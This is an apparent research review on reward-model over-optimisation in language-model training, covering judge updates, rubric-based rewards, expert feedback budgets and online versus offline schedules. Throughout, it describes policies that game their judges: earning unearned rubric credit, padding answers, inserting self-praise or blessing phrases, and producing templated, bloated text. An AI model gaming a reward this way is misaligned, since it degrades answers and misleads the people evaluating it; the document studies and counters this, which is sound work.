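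They suspect that a story improves by small degrees, while a policy that drifts into incoherence, invention or extreme length can get much worse at once. All answers also depend on the same weights, although the estimate assumes that training adjusts each answer's probability separately. Rewarding one long story therefore makes other long stories more probable, including some far worse than any the judge has scored.

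A clean measurement also takes about 1,000 expert-scored answers. Having experts score 100 new answers and averaging the scores is a better way to follow a run in progress, because it takes a tenth of the scoring and measures what matters.

### Stopping on a fall, or refreshing on a schedule

In their prompting loop, Ye and Benton collected new critiques only when a regular check showed a clear fall in the expert's scores. With fine-tuned judges, they skipped the checks and collected new critiques at fixed intervals.

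The two rules require about the same amount of work from the expert. Ten checks of 100 answers each over 500 steps take 1,000 expert scores, while the smallest fine-tuning run on stories used 1,500 new critiques. A check mainly detects trouble, although the loop stores the scored answers for later use. A scheduled update improves the judge whether or not anything has gone wrong.

A fixed schedule is safe only if the judge stays reliable between updates. The judges trained on full critiques generally did, and reasonable changes to the interval made little difference. The scalar judge stayed reliable for less than 200 steps, so a policy would have spent most of a 500-step interval getting worse. Researchers also cannot set the interval from one earlier run, because runs with the same data but different random seeds reached over-optimisation at different points. Over-optimisation also came more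 suddenly on research plans than on stories.

Checks can miss a slow decline. If scores for individual stories have a standard deviation of ten points, the average of 100 stories has a standard error of one point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a one-point drop between checks could be noise. The rule also compares each check only with the one before, so a policy's score could fall a little each time without ever triggering it. Comparing each check with the best one so far would fix this second problem.

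When the expert is asked for more feedback, it hardly seems to matter which answers they read. From a pool of about 100 answers, Ye and Benton tried picking at random, picking those that the judge scored least consistently, and picking those on which judge and expert disagreed most. Neither targeted method produced judges that agreed better with the expert than random selection did. Agreement varied more between two prompts written from the same answers than between selection methods. They tested this only for judges that learn from a handful of answers in the prompt, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

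### How many rounds are worth having

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a prediction for repeated updates. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh judge, and nothing else changes, the gain increases by

β d log k

With the earlier values (α = 1, β = 0.5, d = 2.7), one round gives a gain of 1.36, two rounds 2.30 and four rounds 3.24. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds with a stand-in expert. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy in every round was most robust, though it gave the policy less freedom to improve.

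Updates can also fail to remove a shared weakness. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other so that the evaluator's blind spots persist. An outside expert who criticises the new answers should make this less likely, if the expert notices the fault.

### The retraining test

Ye and Benton tested whether critiques of later answers make a better judge. They took the judges from successive rounds of full-trace distillation on stories and used each to train a new policy from the original starting model. The first-round judge had learned only from critiques of the starting policy's stories, while the second- and third-round judges had also learned from critiques of stories the policy wrote partway through training.

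On stories close to those of the starting policy, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. On stories written after several hundred steps of the new training, the later judges agreed with the expert consistently better than the first-round judge did. Policies trained with the second- or third-round judge recovered the full performance gap, unlike the policy trained with the first-round judge.

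This is good evidence for collecting critiques of current answers, but the later judges had also seen more critiques, about 50% more in the second round and twice as many in the third. The extra critiques probably don't explain the result, because tripling the first batch had made little difference in the earlier runs, and Aouad and colleagues' law would predict only a small gain from 50% more feedback. A judge trained on the same number of critiques, all about the starting policy's stories, would have settled the question. The test also covered only stories and one model, Qwen3-8B.

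Measuring agreement with the expert on the starting policy's answers would not have shown which judge was best, so anyone comparing judges needs some scored answers from later in training. The new policies also learned from a judge whose critiques were about another policy's stories. The critiques apparently have to cover the kind of writing that training leads to, but not necessarily the new policy's own answers. A team could therefore collect feedback in one run and start again with the improved judge without taking more of the expert's time.

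### How policies exploit a rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that follows a rubric when the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, in one set of runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in another. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel and applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

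Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

| Judge in training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the policy was mostly learning from the weak judge how to earn credit it didn't deserve. On HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

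The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as when a criterion requires a medicine's dose and side effects but the answer gives only the dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones could reduce the first group.

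### A stronger judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric omits

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

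The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or on leaving something out. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. They also grew longer and contained more false claims. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. The evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics. The panel's verdicts without rubrics also still came from language models.

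Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. But the steady gains on HealthBench with the stronger judge are less reassuring than they seem, because about three quarters of that test's weight goes to criteria that also reward answers for including something.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs neither an expert nor a panel. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its own prompt. A program then calculates how probable each answer is with and without the rubric:

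gap = average per token of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's rubric score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or very near it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. But because the gap tracks how well the answers meet the rubric, it would presumably not have revealed the bloated medical answers.

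### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

A real judge has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to see how the exploitation of any one of them begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known ones. Their reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format. Each was tried on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

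The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the step by which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
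|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The policy exploited a feature sooner when the feature was more strongly correlated with good answers. This is probably because ordinary training already makes such a feature more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. There were only six runs, but the order was the same for both tasks. If the pattern holds for stories, the qualities to watch are those that good stories have, such as vivid detail, and the expert should see some stories that overdo them.

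How fast the exploitation spread depended on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread much more slowly through the model's answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

The policy that learned to praise itself on HealthBench scored 36.1 on that test, while the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4. But on a general test where a model compares answers, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 of the policy trained without it. The researchers suspect that the model comparing the answers also favored those with self-praise.

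They also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the record of a training run by comparing early and late answers and counting suspicious features. It detected all six cases and estimated when the exploitation began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read the record one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had only one, fairly conspicuous weakness, so a policy whose plots slowly became more predictable would be a harder test.

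### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make shortcuts less dependable by leaving out a random subset of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, each time they calculate rewards. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and make a new selection at the next step.

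Suppose two answers each lead their group by 0.4. The first leads on only one criterion, and the second leads by 0.1 on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 0.2. But the first answer's lead is either 0.4 or 0, while the second's is between 0.1 and 0.3 about 88% of the time. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

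They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to questions from other tests. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model they trained, which had eight billion parameters.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
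|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak but reduced the decline after it. With the full rubric, the policy ended up producing templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in the science run every answer reached the length limit. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also did worse than the unchanged rubric.

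Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped in half the steps, both are absent in only a quarter of them. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach of repairing defects in the rubrics before training.

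Even with half the criteria dropped, the science policy fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, compared with the 57.4% that the policy trained with dropped criteria averaged later. Dropping criteria is therefore mainly useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. It also needs a judge that scores each criterion separately, so it wouldn't work with one that writes a critique and gives a single score.

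### Which remedies need the expert

| Remedy | New expert input |
|---|---|
| Stopping when the expert's score falls | About 100 scores per check |
| Updating a fine-tuned judge | 1,500 to 10,000 critiques per update |
| Retraining from the start with a later judge | None after the first run |
| Using a stronger judge | None |
| Dropping criteria at random | None |
| Comparing probabilities with and without the rubric | None |
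| Adding a criterion for a new fault | Critiques of recent answers |

The remedies that need no new input from the expert rely on standards already in the judge or the rubric. They can make the judge apply those standards more accurately, or make its mistakes harder to exploit, but they don't add missing standards. To find those, someone has to read the new answers and recognise what has gone wrong.

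That reader may not have to be a human expert. In the medical experiment, leading models criticized the bloated answers once the researchers removed the rubrics. Models are less promising substitutes for experts in judging prose, since leading models preferred machine-written sections of research papers to the originals. Human readers can also be misled by new answers. The evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before it. If an expert misses a fault, their critiques would teach the updated judge to miss it too.

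## Online feedback compared with slower routes, and the expert time each needs

Asking an expert for new critiques during training may mean pausing the run while the expert reads. Collecting all the feedback beforehand avoids this, so online feedback is worthwhile only if each judgement improves the model more than one collected in advance.

### Four schedules for the same kind of choice

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several schedules directly in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained a Gemma model with nine billion weights on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, maths and many other subjects. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a simulated person chose between them. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices. It scored both answers, used the Bradley–Terry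 formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

| Schedule | Answers in each comparison | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | After every 25,600 choices, starting from scratch each time |
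| Online | Two from the current policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 choices |

Periodic training takes a lot of compute because each restart trains on all the choices collected so far. With 200,000 choices there are about eight periods, so the restarts process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 periods' worth of choices, 4.5 times as many as a single offline run. The online schedules avoid this by updating the existing models slightly after each batch.

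### The nudge that keeps online training from collapsing

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or learning more slowly prevents it, but both led to worse policies in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. For an answer y compared with an answer y′, the main part of the update is

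change in weights ∝ (p − ½ + ε) ∇log π(y|x)

where p is the reward model's probability that y beats y′, and ε is the nudge. The program applies the formula to both answers. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better answer gets +0.20 and the worse one −0.20. With an ε of 0.02 (an invented value), they get +0.22 and −0.18.

The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. A constant like ε should cancel out when averaged over all the answers the policy might write, so the benefit presumably arises because each update uses only a few of them. Lowering one answer's probability frees probability for text the policy has never produced, some of it nonsense. The nudge makes these decreases slightly weaker than the increases.

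### A measured tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

Information-directed training produced as good a policy from fewer than 20,000 choices as offline training did from 200,000. Each policy's score was the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

The paper's more striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

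win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. They then extended both curves until a million information-directed choices matched a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times as many choices as the offline method actually received.

The projection is sensitive to the ratio of the two values of b. If an information-directed run with n choices matches an offline run with m, then under the formula, m grows in proportion to n raised to that ratio. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold. Aouad and colleagues' law also predicts slow returns from offline comparisons, so a growing advantage is plausible, but its size is a guess.

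Even the tenfold saving may not carry over to human experts. The simulated choices follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, but real people's choices may not. The simulator also provided both the training choices and the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses would still have scored well. Finally, the feedback consisted only of choices. A written critique of a single story can contain several reasons, so better timing may help less with written feedback.

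### Training on current answers with an unchanging judge

In online training, the policy learns from its current answers, and the judge learns from feedback on them. At Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the first without the second in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, training Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary user requests with a fixed reward model. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers to the same prompt more probable relative to the worse one. The researchers used the reward model to pick the two answers and varied how often the policy generated new ones.

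| New answers come from | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% |
| The starting model throughout | 53.2% |
| A copy of the policy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| A copy updated every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| The current policy at every step | 83.1% |

Nearly all the benefit remained when the answers were up to ten steps old. Updating the copy only every 100 steps made training unstable on these requests, but in maths it worked as well as full online training. No expert gave new feedback in these runs, so the gain of 30 points came from fresh answers alone. A language model judged the results. The policies' answers tended to grow longer during training because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which version of each policy to test and again in the test.

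Training on fresh answers can also give worse results if the judge is poor. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on Danish-language tasks with a nine-billion-parameter model. Offline training raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept it there, while online training stayed within 0.2 of the starting level. *CroCo* attributes the weaker online result to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. The differences are small, but they are consistent with over-optimisation.

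### Are written critiques better online?

A search found no experiment that used the same written critiques both offline and online. Offline and online critiques can't be identical, because they concern different answers. A fair test would keep the critic, the number of critiques and the training method the same, and change only when the critic reads the answers.

Ye and Benton's retraining test comes close to isolating the effect of later stories, but the judges that had seen those stories had also learned from more critiques. Luo and colleagues' online stage also used additional critiques. Wang and colleagues gave their judge models the same human critiques throughout, so their experiment shows the value of updating a scorer without new human feedback.

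*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using model-written critiques in maths and science. In its online method, a model critiques the policy's attempts at a problem when all of them fail. The policy revises its attempts and is trained by reinforcement learning on the originals and some of the revisions. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's averages over eight tests, all with answer keys.

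| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, offline | 35.2% |
| GRPO without critiques | 41.2% |
| GRPO first, then fine-tuning on revisions of the remaining failures | 43.2% |
| Critiques during reinforcement learning | 44.0% |
| The same, with extra weight on unfamiliar words in revisions | 47.1% |

The full online method beat offline fine-tuning by 12 points, but reinforcement learning without any critiques accounts for half of that. The fairer comparison is with the policy that received critiques only after GRPO had finished. Using critiques during training beat that policy by less than a point, and the extra weighting added another three. The online version also dropped a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which alone improved GRPO by 1.5 points. So these results provide hardly any evidence that the timing of critiques matters in maths.

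Feedback may not be needed before every update. Luo and colleagues also compared two update schedules for their online stage. The maths average reached 35.3% when the critic read 2,048 new answers before each update, and 38.7% when it read 8,192 answers at once and the policy then made four updates. Larger, less frequent batches would suit human experts much better, if the result holds for writing.

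### Changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

An alternative that uses fewer resources is to leave the policy's weights unchanged and use the critiques to improve its instructions. Unlike in the method that gives a judge better instructions, the improved prompt goes to the policy itself, and there is no reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton tested this with hundreds to thousands of expert samples, repeatedly revising the task prompt using the expert's feedback.

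Prompt optimisation recovered none of the performance gap on Qwen3-8B's stories and 25% of it (about 4.5 points on the expert's scale) on Claude Haiku 4.5's research plans. On both tasks, reinforcement learning recovered about 35% with prompted judges and at least 80% with fine-tuned judges. Ye and Benton conclude that the best results require changing the model's weights.

The failure on stories is surprising because Feedback Descent, a similar method, achieved most of the gain from weight training on one story test. The policies, judges and starting points were different, though. The untrained Llama model in that test scored only 4.2 out of 10, so better instructions may have corrected some obvious faults. Ye and Benton's prompt already included the instruction to write an "engaging, creative, and original" story, and their expert cared about coherence and technique. Prompting alone may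 not improve an eight-billion-parameter model's technique, although the more capable Haiku 4.5 could evidently act on some of the advice.

Prompt optimisation still has practical advantages. It works on models whose weights a team can't change, people can read and edit the resulting prompt, and a bad revision is easy to undo.

### Which answers should the expert read?

Choosing which answers experts assess could also reduce the time needed, if some answers improve the judge more than others. Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing answers carefully, while the DeepMind team got its best results by doing so. The two methods differ in what they choose and in how they estimate a judgement's value for training the judge.

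Information-directed training chooses pairs. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each with its own random starting point, and each predicts which answer the simulated person will prefer. The program picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. With four networks and two pairs, it might look like this:

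| | Predictions that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Pair B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In both pairs, either answer seems about equally likely to be chosen. The networks' predictions differ for pair A, so the choice will show which of them were closer to the truth. For pair B, every network predicts that the answers are about equally good, so the choice will be mostly chance. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

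Ye and Benton chose single answers. Picking the answers that the judge grades least consistently misses its consistent mistakes. For example, a judge that always overrates similes will give a story full of them a high grade every time. Picking the answers on which judge and expert disagree most would catch that mistake, but it wouldn't save any grading, because the expert has to grade the whole pool before the program can choose.

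Random selection produces many pairs of nearly identical answers, and an expert's choice between two such answers teaches the judge almost nothing. But a critique of almost any story reveals something about the expert's taste, so choosing stories at random is less likely to waste the expert's time. Also, Ye and Benton tested selection only for judges that learn from a handful of examples.

Choosing answers by uncertainty can also lead to uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing method has uncertain estimates of how the two poor answers compare with the good one, so it keeps producing the poor ones to reduce that uncertainty. But it compares them with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With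 a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for leaving the starting policy weakens.

Comparing new answers with a fixed, poor reference answer doesn't solve the problem, because the new answers nearly always win. Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy's answers with the previous policy's. Scores avoid much of this difficulty, since an expert who scores every story from 0 to 100 places them all on one scale.

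Another approach rewards the policy for writing answers unlike those in past comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each pair of answers as a list of numbers ψ that describes how the two differ. They calculate

bonus = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where γ sets the size of the bonus and V summarises the past pairs. Suppose 99 past pairs differed only in length and none in plot. With γ = 1 and the simplest starting value for V, a new pair that differs by one unit of length has a bonus of 1/√(1 + 99), or 0.1. A pair that differs by one unit of plot has a bonus of 1.

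After three rounds of online training, the bonus raised the win rate from 72.5% to 74.1% on prompts like those in training and from 91.2% to 92.8% on general requests. A model supplied the preferences. These gains are much smaller than DeepMind's, but the baseline already trained online. DeepMind's tenfold saving combines online training, the nudge and the choice of pairs, so it overstates the effect of choosing pairs alone.

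### Expert budgets in hours

Ye and Benton's expert was a language model, so nobody has timed a person doing this work. The estimates in the table assume a working year of 2,000 hours and 15 minutes to read a thousand-word story, write a detailed critique and decide on a score, which is more cautious than the ten minutes in earlier examples. Ye and Benton give only the order of magnitude of the total for direct training, so the table's figure is inferred from the statement that rubrics needed about 50 times fewer samples than direct training.

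| Training on stories | Expert samples | Hours | Working years | Gap recovered | Hours per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the expert's scores | 150,000 | 37,500 | 19 | 100% | 960 |
| Fine-tuned judge, heavy budget | 50,000 | 12,500 | 6 | 100% | 320 |
| Fine-tuned judge, ultra-light budget | 7,500 | 1,875 | 0.9 | about 80% | 60 |
| Judge with examples for each topic | 5,000 | 1,250 | 0.6 | about 35% | 90 |
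| Judge with rubrics | 3,000 | 750 | 0.4 | up to 35% | 55 |

Rubrics need the least expert time in total, but they take about as much time per point gained as the ultra-light fine-tuned judge, which gains more than twice as many points. Closing the last fifth of the gap takes a lot of expert time, because going from the ultra-light to the heavy budget requires another 10,600 hours for about eight points, or about 1,300 hours per point.

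Research plans could take much longer to judge. If direct training needed 100,000 samples, fine-tuning a judge would need about 10,000. An alignment researcher who spent an hour on each plan would need about five years of full-time work to judge those 10,000.

### When a score is quicker than a critique

Comparing methods by sample count assumes that a score takes as much expert time as a critique. This was fair in Ye and Benton's experiments, where the expert was Claude and always wrote a critique before giving a score. But direct training uses only the scores, and a human expert could give those without writing anything.

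If a score alone takes five minutes, direct training takes 12,500 hours of expert time, the same as the heavy fine-tuning run with full critiques. The ultra-light run still takes 1,875 hours, so its saving shrinks from 20-fold to less than sevenfold. In general, if a critique takes k times as long as a score, the saving in hours is the saving in samples divided by k. However, people may score less consistently when they don't write down their reasons, and direct training might then need more scores.

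Most samples in the rubric run serve to test rubrics and check progress, so they need only quick scores. At most 800 of the 3,000 samples need critiques, so the run would take about 380 hours of expert time instead of 750. But the expert also writes 20 candidate rubrics in each of four rounds, which the sample count omits. At an hour per rubric, this would add 80 hours.

### Waiting for the expert

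Each update in the ultra-light run needs 1,500 new critiques, or 375 hours of work. One full-time expert would need more than nine weeks per update, and the run's total of 7,500 critiques implies three such updates. Ten experts could finish each update in about a week, but their tastes would differ, and a judge may learn best from long critiques by one consistent expert.

DeepMind's online schedule is even less suitable for scarce experts. Collecting 20,000 choices at 64 per update would pause training about 310 times. If experts completed one batch each working day, training would take more than a year. If the task doesn't require rare expertise, the schedule could work with many people who each make one quick choice.

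Graphics processors may also sit idle in the meantime. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 for most of their runs, and a team that kept that many reserved during a one-week pause would waste 6,720 processor-hours. The team could instead use them for another project, or keep training the policy against the old judge and risk over-optimisation.

Running steps at the same time helps when feedback takes minutes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, comparing a small judge's critiques with the human ones and updating the second reward model raised the time per training step from 156 seconds to 289. Starting the comparisons while the judge was still writing other critiques cut this to 196 seconds. However, those human critiques already existed, and overlapping the work would not make up for a delay of several weeks.

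### Computing in exchange for expert time

Methods that save expert time often require more computation. In DeepMind's online schedule, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts for every 64 choices, or 32 answers per choice. At that rate, 20,000 choices require 640,000 answers.

Each training step in Ye and Benton's story runs produced 64 stories. With rubrics, the judge graded each story six times, for a total of 384 gradings per step. An expert reading the stories in place of the judge would need 16 hours per step.
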